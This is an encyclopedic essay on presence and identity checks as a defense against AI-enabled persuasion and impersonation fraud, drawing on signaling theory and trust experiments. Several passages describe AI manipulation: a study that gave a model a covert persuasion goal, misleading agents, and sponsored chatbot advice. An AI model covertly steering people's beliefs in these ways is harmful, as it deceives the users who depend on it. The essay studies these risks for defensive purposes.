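# Physical presence and verified identity as a defense against AI-driven persuasion

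## What the defense is and the argument for it

Physical presence and verified identity are two kinds of proof that people can demand before they trust a message or act on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write, speak and appear on video as if they were people, in thousands of conversations at once. Under this defense, when the stakes are high, people act on a message only if it comes with something that takes effort to produce and is hard to fake, such as a meeting in the same room or proof that a real, identified person sent it.

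Suppose a finance officer at a medium-sized company gets a call late on a Friday from someone who sounds like the chief financial officer. The caller says that a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, that the company has to send $400,000 to a new account before the banks close, and that nobody else should know yet. The finance officer has heard the chief financial officer's voice every week for six years, but this could be a voice clone, an AI-made copy that a fraudster built from recordings of public talks. Under the defense, the finance officer disregards how the caller sounds and pays only after the chief financial officer has come to the desk in person or passed a check that a fraudster could not.

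The officer is invented, but this type of fraud is common. Police call it business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and redirects a payment. IC3, the FBI's center for internet crime complaints, put the losses at $3 billion in 2025. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI tied only about 1% of that, a little over $30 million, to AI-written emails and cloned voices, but warned that its AI figures could be too low. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses across all types of AI-enabled fraud.

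### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and impersonation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Some scholars limit the word to reasoned argument, and others extend it to threats. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition between these two. It excludes coercion, which works through threats or incentives that the target cannot resist, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Within persuasion, it distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which deceives people or exploits their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons.

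Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. Plenty of manipulation involves no deception. A caller who plays on the officer's fear of losing a job, for example, may say nothing untrue. Impersonation is a narrower form of deception, in which someone pretends to be a particular person whom the target knows or would obey. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) contrasts impersonation with the sockpuppet, an online persona of someone who could exist but does not.

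El-Sayed and colleagues admitted that the line between reasoning and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. The defense avoids this problem because it checks only the source of a request, not the argument. It therefore rejects an honest, well-reasoned request in a cloned voice but accepts a bullying one from the real chief financial officer.

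*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the outcome from harm in the process, which helps explain why the defense should stop even a request for money that is owed. Suppose a real supplier clones the executive's voice to get a due invoice paid sooner. The money goes where it should, so there may be no harm in the outcome. There is still harm in the process, because the officer's decision rested on a false belief that the supplier planted.

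*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately leaves out intent. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a conversational model he was testing, was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of that. A check designed to detect pretenders would be of little use in a case like his.

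### Four ways an AI can persuade

The cloned voice on the phone is an AI posing as someone the officer knows. It is persuasive because of the officer's relationship with the executive, and it stops being persuasive once the officer learns who is really calling.

An AI can also pose as many unknown people. For example, the officer might look up the supplier before paying and find two hundred warm reviews and a lively forum thread, all produced by one operator. The number of accounts is much more persuasive than any single account. Burtell and Woodside attributed the influence of such crowds to conformity. People drift toward the views they think others hold, so a false impression of popularity can sway them. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party runs many fake identities to gain the influence of many people.

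An AI can also speak through a real person. The real chief financial officer might come to the desk and ask for a payment after spending the morning with a chatbot that argued for it. A hired caller who reads out an AI's script plays the same role more knowingly. Both are stand-ins, people who lend a body, voice or account to words that someone or something else chose. Adler and colleagues gave the example of a user who hands a verified dating profile to an AI to run a romance scam.

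Finally, an AI can speak openly as an AI. The company's own software assistant might review the invoice and recommend paying today, and nobody would mistake it for a colleague. Burtell and Woodside imagined a companion chatbot that, when its user asks what to have for dinner, names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. In these cases people know they are dealing with an AI but may not know its aim. Akbulut and colleagues tested this situation in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and had it discuss public policy, finance or health with people. The model was able to change both beliefs and behavior.

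Some cases do not fit neatly among these. Adler and colleagues described "misleading agents," AI programs that admit to being AI but claim to act for a customer who does not exist. The target knows they are dealing with an AI but wrongly believes it represents a real person.

### Who has to appear

"In person" can refer to either end of the conversation, and proposals often blur the two.

One requirement is that the persuader appear in person. For example, a finance officer might refuse to pay until the chief financial officer is in the room. This gives the finance officer evidence about who is making the request.

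The other is that the target appears in person before acting. For example, the company's bank will not release $400,000 to a new account until the finance officer comes to a branch and signs. This gives the bank evidence about who is giving the order. But if the voice on the phone was a clone, the deceived officer still carries a genuine passport and passes every identity check. Any protection must then come from another part of the trip, perhaps the delay or a clerk who asks what the payment is for.

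The two rules also burden different people. If the persuader must appear, an honest executive who is abroad cannot get an urgent payment made. Requiring the target to appear instead burdens the person the rule is meant to protect.

In identity schemes, the in-person appearance may have taken place years earlier. Adler and colleagues pointed out that someone who appeared in person to get a passport can later use it to enroll in a digital scheme from home. Anyone who receives a later message from that person then relies on a physical meeting they never saw.

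### Where the idea came from

Early work on AI and influence considered checks that a user is human as one measure among many. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. It lists possible remedies for automated propaganda, including requiring "proof of personhood" to post on social media, for example through a live video at sign-up or occasional tests later. This proposal had the fairly modest aim of countering accounts that fetch text from a language model and publish it with no human involved.

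Burtell and Woodside considered several responses to AI persuasion. A ban would address the whole problem, but almost anything can persuade, even the order in which a website shows its videos, so a ban would have to cover a large part of AI or miss much of the persuasion. Governments could instead restrict powerful systems to trusted operators, but they would have to agree on whom to trust. Identifying AI agents clearly, through detection tools, hidden signatures in the text or a legal duty to disclose, would reduce some of the harm but not all of it, because people may be persuaded even when they know they are dealing with an AI.

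They thought truthful AI was promising but unfinished. As systems grow more capable, people find it harder to check what the systems tell them. Training a model to report its beliefs honestly could also reward a model that holds convenient false ones. Legal remedies had gaps too. American regulators allow advertisers "puffery", such as calling a product the best ever, because customers discount it, but customers might not discount the same claim from an assistant they trust.

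Burtell and Woodside concluded that none of the four would be fully effective. An obstacle for most of them was that rules for AI companies do not bind a fraudster with a private copy of a model. Anyone could rent the computing power to run an openly released model the size of GPT-3 for less than $20 an hour, and a thief who stole a model could copy it without limit.

Others wanted to use criminal law. In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a ban on making "counterfeit people". Three years later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus renewed the call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

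The 2024 proposal by Adler and colleagues would let people prove that they are human, whereas marking machines requires their operators to cooperate. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. Each person can get only a limited number, and the credential need not reveal who the holder is. The proposal relied on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Tobin South, one of the co-authors, explained the offline limit in MIT News' *3 Questions*: "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the office where Americans get their driving licenses. South also warned that visiting a government office is itself a risk in some countries, and that some people might lose the freedom to speak online if there were no other way to get a credential.

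### The argument in five premises

Neither the personhood proposal nor the earlier papers include the broader claim that presence and verification protect against AI persuasion in general. That claim needs its own argument, which follows.

1. Much AI persuasion works because the target is wrong about who or what is speaking.
2. Honest people can give a signal that an AI's operator cannot give, or can give only at a ruinous price.
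3. The signal vouches for the words, not merely for a body or an account.
4. People demand the signal when it matters.
5. The check does not itself make people easier to persuade.

If all five premises hold, people who insist on the signal escape much of the persuasion that AI makes possible. The defense depends on every premise, so moderate weakness in several of them makes it much less effective. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of harmful AI persuasion depends on a mistake about the speaker, that the signal exposes the mistake nine times in ten, and that people ask for it half the time. The defense then stops a little under a quarter of the harm, before subtracting any harm the check causes.

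Whether the premise about mistaken sources is true depends on how much AI persuasion hides its source. The premise fits cloned voices and fake reviewers, but not a software assistant that everyone knows to be software. It also assumes that people cannot tell AI from a human by listening or reading. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) cited evidence that people judge whether a writer is human by shallow features of language, which are often poor guides. In its experiment, AI agents joined online discussions as either supportive or contrarian characters, to test whether people's guesses depended on manner alone.

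A signal helps distinguish an executive from a fraudster only if it is harder for the fraudster to produce. A high price alone is not enough. Adler and colleagues objected to paid accounts as a test of humanness, arguing that fees burden poorer users most and fail to deter the most profitable abuse. A physical body looks more promising as a signal. Burtell and Woodside listed the lack of a body among the reasons AI might persuade less well than people do, since an AI can signal authenticity only through a digital interface.

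The argument for this defense needs some link between the proof of presence or identity and the message. When a chief financial officer makes a request in person, the person receiving it learns who is making it but not where it came from. Similarly, an online credential shows that a person opened an account, but not who or what writes the posts. The speaker might, for example, have to answer for the words afterward, or have reason to refuse to say them.

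People have to keep demanding the signal even under pressure. The caller on Friday afternoon asked for speed and secrecy, the two things most likely to keep an employee from checking. Adler and colleagues offered a reason to expect that habits could adjust. They borrowed the "unraveling result" from economics, which concerns people who can prove a favorable fact but don't have to. Those with the best facts disclose them, which makes those who stay silent look worse. Those with the next best facts then disclose too, until silence itself counts as bad news. Adler and colleagues applied this idea to AI agents that could show that a trustworthy person stands behind them. If the same reasoning held in the finance office, a caller's refusal to be checked would give the officer a reason not to pay.

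The last premise concerns how people respond to a successful check, since a verified badge or a handshake may lead them to lower their guard afterward. Adler and colleagues expected credentials to make verified statements online more credible and unverified ones less so. Goldstein and colleagues worried that a propagandist's account could become more credible, and so more persuasive, by passing a check than if there had been no check at all. They called this possibility underexplored and left it to future research.

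## Costly signals and what makes them hard to fake

The defense depends on a signal that is much harder for a fraudster to give than for an honest person. Economists and biologists have studied such signals since the 1970s, in a field called signaling theory. They compare what a sender gives up to produce a signal with what the sender gains from it, both for honest senders and for pretenders.

### Spence's job market

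Employers often learn how productive people are only after hiring them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could reveal this in advance even if it taught applicants nothing useful.

In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. The employer cannot tell which is which, but can see each applicant's level of education, y. Counting money, time and effort, reaching level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Applicants get either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount costs them more without raising their pay.

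A less productive applicant earns 1 without education and nets 2 − y* with it, so they skip it if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − y*/2 with education, which beats 1 if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, for example, a less productive applicant would net 0.5 with education instead of 1 without it, while a more productive one nets 1.25. The employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive turns out to be right, so the employer keeps relying on it.

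The range of workable thresholds depends on the gap in costs. If each unit of education costs the less productive group a₁ and the more productive group a₂, the threshold must lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. When the two costs are equal, no threshold works and the employer learns nothing from an applicant's education. Spence noticed that employers might still require it, and applicants would keep getting it because employers would assume anyone without it was less productive. An identity check that fraudsters pass as easily as customers could stay in use in the same way.

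A signal also has to be available at a suitable cost. Spence imagined a case where education was available only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit would be too little to set the more productive applicants apart, and three would cost more than the higher wage was worth to anyone. Similarly, if a company required suppliers to fly in to confirm every $200 refund, neither fraudsters nor honest suppliers would come.

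For messages, Spence's condition is that the signal costs honest senders less than they gain by being believed, and dishonest senders more than they gain. The chief financial officer can walk to the finance officer's desk in two minutes, but a fraudster abroad with a cloned voice would need a convincing double to appear there in person.

### Why honest signals can be cheap

Biologists faced a similar puzzle in explaining why evolution would favor a peacock's tail, which takes energy to grow and makes the bird easier to catch. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, suggested that such features are handicaps that help the choosing sex by testing a mate's quality. This idea became known as the handicap principle, and many people took it to mean that a signal has to be costly to be reliable.

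The handicap principle was controversial until 1990, when Grafen proved it mathematically in *Biological signals as handicaps*. He showed that, under fairly general assumptions, a stable system of signals exists wherever the principle's conditions hold, and that every stable system of signals meets those conditions.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argued that biologists, including Grafen, had misread this result. In Grafen's model, the same increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one, so each male displays only as much as is worthwhile in his condition. Evolution therefore favors efficient displays, whereas Zahavi thought that waste itself kept signals honest. Penn and Számadó cited later theoretical work showing that the costs honest signalers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Signals can also be honest because senders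 differ in how much they stand to gain.

In an extreme example from *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001), an animal of quality q sends a signal claiming quality s. The signal has no cost if s is no higher than q, and kills the animal if s is higher. Every animal then claims exactly its true quality, at no cost. Gentler penalties can work nearly as well if they rise steeply once a claim exceeds the truth. Measuring only the costs to honest animals would therefore miss the penalty for lying that keeps them honest.

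The black bib on a male sparrow's throat is the classic, if somewhat disputed, example of a cheap signal. It advertises fighting ability and takes little to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their ability. They can do this because a fight soon exposes a bluff. A peahen has no comparable way to check a peacock's genes before mating. Lachmann and colleagues expected people to behave much like the birds, using cheap signals when they share an interest or can check a claim. They expected costly signals when people meet only once, when nobody can check a claim, and when the gain from lying outweighs the likely punishment.

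Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to send and don't commit the sender to anything. Such talk can still be honest when the speaker and listener want similar things. Bergstrom and Lachmann's *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* showed this in a standard model in which one animal decides whether to give up a resource to a relative who may need it more. In that model, honest signals that cost nothing were possible under very general conditions and left all the animals better off than the costly signals studied in earlier work.

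This helps explain why proof of identity can be useful even if it costs an honest person almost nothing. The finance officer and the real chief financial officer both want the company to keep its money, and an executive who lied about an invoice could be fired. The finance officer can therefore rely on the executive's word, as long as it really is the executive talking.

Lachmann and colleagues also saw a weakness in signals whose cost lies in producing them. Senders keep finding cheaper ways to produce the same signal, and enough of these innovations can make it unreliable. When the cost comes from receivers who punish liars, senders can't reduce it in this way. AI has made polished letters and imitations of familiar voices much cheaper to produce. It does not directly shorten the prison sentence for fraud, but the threat of prison deters only people who think the police could find them.

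### Costly signals, unfakeable signals and conventions

Judith Donath, who studies online communities, applied these ideas to the internet. In the 1990s, her *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* described identity as both essential and ambiguous in a world without bodies. *Signals, cues and meaning*, a draft chapter from 2011, sorted signals by how they relate to the quality they advertise.

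A handicap signal uses up some of the quality it shows. Someone who buys drinks for a whole bar, for example, spends money to show wealth. Nobody can produce an index signal without having the quality it indicates. Donath's examples include a tiger that scratches a tree higher than a smaller tiger can reach. The scratch need not take the big tiger any extra effort. A conventional signal, such as a wedding ring or a typed claim about one's age, has its meaning only because people agree on it. Conventional signals dominate online, and they stay reliable only if lying brings little benefit or somebody punishes it.

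A costly signal shows only that the sender had the resource it required. Donath pointed out that buying a full racing outfit takes money but no skill at cycling. For the same reason, paid accounts are a weak test of whether a user is human.

Donath warned that even index signals, which look safer, can be faked because people are inventive and can fake almost anything, much as a small tiger might learn to stand on a box to pass for a larger one. Donath suggested that a website could keep members honest about their age by quizzing them on the popular culture of the years they claimed to remember, but a chatbot could now answer for them.

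Physical presence can be any of these types of signal, depending on what the observer already knows. When the finance officer sees an executive they have worked with for six years, the familiar face and body are close to an index of identity. When a stranger arrives and claims to be the supplier's lawyer, the visit shows only that someone thought the trip worth making and that a human is involved, perhaps only as a stand-in. The stranger's business card is a convention, and anyone can print one.

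### What happened when cover letters became cheap

Job applications offer some of the best evidence of what happens when AI removes the effort behind a signal. A letter tailored to one job used to take time to write, so it was a rough sign of effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether this was still true on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data covered 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

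They estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the application. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, this averaged about a minute and a half. To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, they had a language model grade it on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood its goal. The five criteria about tailoring counted double, and a worker who pasted in an old proposal almost unchanged scored zero on those five. On a small test set, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

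Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference in score was worth only a $14.85 lower bid. Scores had risen on average and become more varied, so the drop was not caused by proposals starting to look alike.

In the earlier period, a higher score predicted that the worker, if hired, would finish the job with a five-star rating, but in the later period Galdin and Silbert found no reliable link. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer effort from the writing.

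Comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of losing the signal from AI's other effects on this market. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model from pre-ChatGPT data and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, which hurt them once price mattered more, and their ratings and other visible details revealed very little about their ability. The simulation describes an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave some weight to a tailored proposal.

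The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin described employers receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes, a situation where even a little information beyond the price is valuable.

Individual workers still had good reason to use the AI. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also studied Freelancer.com and found that workers with access to its writing tool sent better-tailored letters and got more callbacks. The weakest writers improved the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) reported a similar boost for weaker applicants but no increase in interviews, because AI mainly improved the standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on excellent letters written by people.

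The economist Bo Cowgill, interviewed about the paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, said that AI can flatten the differences between applicants in some conditions and sharpen them in others. If skilled people get more out of the tool than unskilled people do, for instance, its output may be a clearer signal of skill. This is little help in spotting fraud, since a practiced fraudster may be one of the tool's most skilled users.

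The Freelancer.com employers did at least learn to discount the weakened signal soon after ChatGPT came out. They were well placed to learn because they could compare dozens of proposals at once and see how the finished job turned out. A finance officer has less chance to learn, since they may hear only one cloned voice in a career.

### When a fake pays

Fraudsters once had to choose between a convincing story and a large audience. *The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) argues that AI agents remove this tradeoff. Researching a target and inventing a suitable story used to take weeks of human work. An agent can do both for thousands of people at once, and the cost of each additional target approaches zero.

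An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost per target. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Attack | Cost per target | Chance of success | Gain from a success | Average gain per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | $0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| Local visit | $25 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| Flight to visit a very rich target | €2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | €95 million | €95,000 |

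A million of these messages would cost $10,000 and bring in about $100,000, while a million visits would cost $25 million and bring in the same amount. Cheap messages also make very small thefts worthwhile, and Zafar and colleagues gave rental deposits and application fees as examples. If one person in a thousand pays a fake fee of $20, the fraudster collects an average of two cents per target, twice the cost of the message.

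An honest supplier also pays $25 for the visit, but can expect to collect the $1,000 almost every time. This difference in expected gain lets the visit separate honest suppliers from dishonest ones, as Penn and Számadó said was possible. It works only as long as people remain suspicious of visitors. If they become so trusting that more than one dishonest visit in 40 succeeds, those visits become profitable.

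Visitors also risk arrest, which can matter more than the fare. Suppose each visit carries a 1% chance of arrest, and the fraudster would pay $50,000 to avoid arrest. This adds $500 to the cost of the visit, and the fraud now has to succeed more than half the time to break even. A fraudster can pay someone else to make the visit and take on much of that risk.

None of this does much to protect very rich targets. An average gain of €95,000 would pay for any flight, and probably for forged papers, an actor and a lawyer. The €2,000 fare alone would make the attack unprofitable only if the chance of success were below 1 in 47,500. Cost limits the number of attacks more than it protects the people with the most to lose. They need a check that an impostor is very unlikely to pass, however much money is spent.

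Zafar and colleagues went further, concluding that trying to tell real people from fake ones is futile and that security systems should judge what someone is trying to do instead of who they appear to be. Their case is strong for text, voice and video, which AI makes cheap to produce. It is weaker for visits in person, because AI has done little to lower the cost of travel.

### The burden on honest people with little money

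A costly signal also burdens honest people, and the poorest may be unable to afford it. A visit might cost a salaried employee with a car $25, but cost an hourly worker $150 in lost wages and bus fares. If being believed is worth $100 to each of them, only the employee will make the trip. Anyone who treats a missed visit as a sign of fraud will wrongly suspect the worker.

Spence's model shows how unfair this can become, even between groups with identical abilities and costs. If employers require an education level of 1.1 from men and 1.9 from women, both thresholds separate more productive applicants from less productive ones. But after subtracting the cost of education, a more productive man is left with 1.45 and an equally productive woman with 1.05. Nothing in the market makes the two thresholds converge. Spence also pointed out that employers' beliefs can drive a group out of a market,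 so employers never see the evidence that would correct those beliefs.

These problems are a reason to burden honest people as little as possible. In Spence's model, raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 wastes more of the applicants' resources without improving the sorting. Lachmann and colleagues' work suggests going further, with checks that place no burden on honest people and penalties that fall only on liars. Such penalties have to reach the fraudster, and they can fall on the wrong person. Lachmann and colleagues found that when receivers sometimes misread a signal, honest senders are penalized too.

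The party that wants the proof can also pay for it. A bank could send an employee to a customer's home instead of making the customer come to a branch. This would save the customer time and bus fare, but a fraudster would still have to find someone to open the door and pose as the customer.

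## How trust forms face to face and through screens

A fraudster who visits in person has to spend money and risk arrest. But people who talk in person usually come to trust each other sooner than people who type. For the defense to work, meeting in person also has to help them judge whom to trust.

*Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (Bos, Olson and colleagues, 2002) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects others to behave well. Experimenters measure it by having people risk money on each other's good faith. One method is the trust game, which *Predicting Trust Using Automated Assessment of Multivariate Interactional Synchrony* (2022) used with 135 pairs who had just talked on Skype. One player gets a dollar and decides how much of it to give to a partner. The experimenter triples the gift, and the partner decides how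 much to send back. A player who gives the whole dollar comes out ahead only if the partner returns more than a dollar. The size of the gift measures the player's trust, and the amount returned measures the partner's trustworthiness.

Most studies comparing face-to-face and on-screen communication use social dilemmas. In these games, the group earns the most if everyone contributes to a common pot, but each player can earn more by holding back. A player who contributes shows both trust and trustworthiness, by relying on the others and declining to exploit them.

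### What the theories predict

Social presence theory comes from *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications*, a 1976 book by John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie. The theory ranks media by how real and present they make the other person seem. Meeting in person comes first, followed by video, the phone and text, and the theory predicts that warmth and trust will follow the same order.

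Media richness theory, which Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed in the 1980s, produces much the same ranking for a different reason. A rich medium allows quick replies and carries tone of voice and facial expression as well as words. The theory predicts that people need a rich medium for ambiguous matters but only a plain one for clear facts. An email would be enough for sending an invoice number but not for judging whether a new partner means well.

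*Media Naturalness and the Ability to Predict Generosity* (White, Neufeld and Roghanizad, 2016) discusses two later theories that differ on whether practice can close the gap. Media naturalness theory holds that human brains evolved for conversation in person, so any screen is a handicap. According to channel expansion theory, people get more out of a medium as they gain experience with it. If that is right, older experiments may exaggerate the disadvantage of screens for people who now use them every day.

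### Groups that met, called or typed

Communication makes people more cooperative, and talking in person has a larger effect than exchanging written messages. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites reviews by David Sally in 1995 and Daniel Balliet as showing that meeting and talking raises cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. The effect was 1.21 for discussion in person and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the typical person who has talked face to face cooperates more than about 89% of people who could not communicate, while the typical person who has exchanged written messages cooperates more than about 68% of them.

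Rocco (1996), in *Cooperative Efforts in Electronic Contexts*, tested whether trust formed in person could carry over to email. Groups of six, mostly strangers, played 28 rounds of a social dilemma and stopped to talk after rounds 10, 15 and 20. Three groups talked around a table for ten minutes at each break, and six used an email list for half an hour. Another three also used email but had done a team-building exercise in person the day before.

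The groups that talked in person cooperated steadily from their first discussion onward. The groups that had only email found the most profitable plan faster and agreed to follow it, but after each discussion one or two players broke the agreement, others did the same, and cooperation collapsed. The groups that had met the day before reached stable cooperation only after their second email discussion, a delay Rocco blamed on inexperience with email. Rocco's 1998 paper, which later researchers cite more often, also concluded that some initial contact in person can repair trust that breaks down electronically.

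The groups that met first had only 18 people in total, and they had also done a team-building exercise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being in the same room from the effect of the exercise. Strangers who get acquainted over a network, even by text chat, can build nearly as much trust as strangers who meet in person, and an AI with time to chat could do the same.

Bos and colleagues compared conversation in person, by video, by phone and by text chat in a game played by 66 groups of three. The groups played 30 rounds and could talk after every five. Each player received 30 tokens a round. Tokens that players invested for themselves doubled. Tokens in the group's pot tripled and were split equally, so contributors got back only one token for each one they put in. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 90 tokens, compared with 60 if nobody contributed. If one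 player held back everything while the other two contributed everything, the holdout earned 120 and the others 60. The top earner also received a bonus every five rounds, which made it tempting to hold back a few tokens.

Over the whole game, only the text-chat groups earned significantly less than the others. The groups that met in person started with high levels of cooperation and stayed there, but the video and phone groups took longer to reach those levels, which Bos and colleagues called "delayed trust". They also found "fragile trust" in the video and phone groups. Between discussions, cooperation fell more in these groups than in those that met, as players broke agreements and others retaliated.

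The phone groups did about as well as the video groups, which was surprising because the phones were cheap and the video system was elaborate, with directional sound and near eye contact. Social presence theory and media richness theory would both have predicted an advantage for video. The medium mattered more in other experiments. In *The Effect of Communication Media on Cooperation*, Brosig and Weimann ran seven experiments that differed only in how people communicated beforehand. The level and stability of cooperation varied with the medium, even though people said much the same things.

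Bos and colleagues, discussing an early version of Wilson, Straus and McEvily's *All in due time* (2006), reported that members of three-person groups trusted each other less by email than in person, but that the difference shrank over time. In Rocco's email groups, however, trust fell over time. Whether trust grows may depend on whether members keep their early promises.

Some of the effect of distance comes from how far away people believe someone is. Bradner and Mark (2002), in *Why Distance Matters*, had people work with a partner by video or instant messaging and varied whether they thought the partner was in the same city or a distant one. Those who believed their partner was far away were more likely to deceive them and cooperated less at first. A fraudster could therefore get some of the benefit of being nearby by claiming to be in a branch across town.

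### Video calls in recent experiments

Recent comparisons find a smaller gap in cooperation. In *Social gaze dynamics in teams*, Nieken and Reuscher (2026) studied 68 teams of three, half of which talked for five minutes in person and half by video. Each member then decided privately how many puzzle pieces to contribute to the team, from 0 to 12. Each piece earned every member six points, but a member who contributed x pieces lost x² points. A selfish player would therefore contribute three pieces, although the team earned most if everyone contributed nine.

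Teams that met in person contributed an average of 18.65 pieces, compared with 17.03 for teams on video, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also gave similar answers on all six measures of social presence. These results fit poorly with the idea of delayed trust, because people made their only decision right after a first conversation, when a delay should matter most. Other results did hint at an advantage for meeting. People who met in person looked into each other's eyes more than twice as often, and they made up 73% of those who gave exactly nine pieces. A larger sample might have found a modest difference. The partitions between people who met may also have reduced the advantage, since their cut-outs showed only the other person's upper body.

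Results for text may be changing too. In a laboratory game, young adults reached and kept cooperative agreements as well in a Facebook group or an online chat as they did in person. This fits channel expansion theory better than the idea that our brains need us to be in the same room.

People may feel closer to someone in person without learning more from them. Jabotinsky and Sarel (2020) found in *Let it Flow* that information seemed to flow just as well in video conferences as in meetings, but people who met in person felt more strongly that they were sharing it. Marie-Catherine Mignault and colleagues studied first impressions among strangers who got to know each other in pairs, 938 of them on Zoom and 306 in person (described by Young, 2024, for the British Psychological Society). Both groups judged personality about equally well overall, though their accuracy differed for traits such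 as extraversion, according to UBC Okanagan's *Can meeting by Zoom affect a first impression* (2024).

### More trust and better-placed trust

In most of these experiments, players gained by trusting more because their partners were real people, many of whom were willing to cooperate if others did. A player who expected cooperation contributed more, which encouraged the others to do the same. Trusting a fraudster does not make the fraudster honest, so higher cooperation in these games does not show that people who meet are better at choosing whom to trust.

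A few experiments measured judgment directly. In one, by He and colleagues, paired players each chose whether to cooperate in a one-time game. If both cooperated, each got €8, and if neither did, each got €4. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got €12. The researchers analyzed the choices of 276 people.

Among people who chose before meeting, 21% cooperated. Sitting across from each other in silence for ten seconds raised this only to 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two minutes of conversation without promises raised it to 43%, and two minutes of unrestricted conversation raised it to 77%.

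After the conversation or silent meeting, players also estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate, on a scale from 0 to 100. Players who had talked freely rated partners who cooperated about 37 points higher, on average, than partners who did not. After a silent meeting, the difference was only about two points, and players' estimates were no better than guessing. He and colleagues attributed about 74% of the total rise in cooperation to changes in what players believed about their partner, including greater optimism about everyone as well as better judgment. They did not test phones or video, so the benefit may come from talking rather than from being in the room.

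White and colleagues had 98 people talk to a stranger in person for five minutes and 107 do so over high-definition video on a 60-inch screen. Participants learned only after the conversation that they could give the stranger up to $6, in steps of $2, and that the researchers would double the gift. They also guessed how much the stranger had given them and earned $8 if they were right.

The average gift was almost the same in both groups, at $4.49 in person and $4.47 by video, and the average guess was also similar. But 66% of the guesses were exactly right in person, compared with 33% by video. Randomly shuffling the guesses within each group would have made about a third of them right, so the video callers did about as well as chance. Their errors differed between larger and smaller gifts.

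| Partner's actual gift | Guessed $4 or $6 after meeting | Guessed $4 or $6 after a video call |
|---|---|---|
| $4 or $6 | 60 of 75 (80%) | 66 of 89 (74%) |
| $0 or $2 | 6 of 23 (26%) | 17 of 18 (94%) |

Both groups were good at recognizing generous partners, but the video callers also expected generosity from nearly every ungenerous one. They seem to have assumed that the stranger would act as they had. Their guesses correlated strongly with their own gifts (0.77), while there was no such link among people who met in person.

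This is the best evidence here that meeting in person can improve judgment. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Can we judge cooperativeness over Zoom?* described two experiments with the same pattern, in which correcting the video to restore eye contact made no noticeable difference. Mahdi Roghanizad, one of White's co-authors, was involved in that work, so it is not an independent check. Other researchers have found that strangers cannot reliably pick out uncooperative people after small talk in person. The in-person advantage is also hard to reconcile with Mignault's finding that people judge personality about as well on Zoom, although generosity with money may be harder to read than extraversion.

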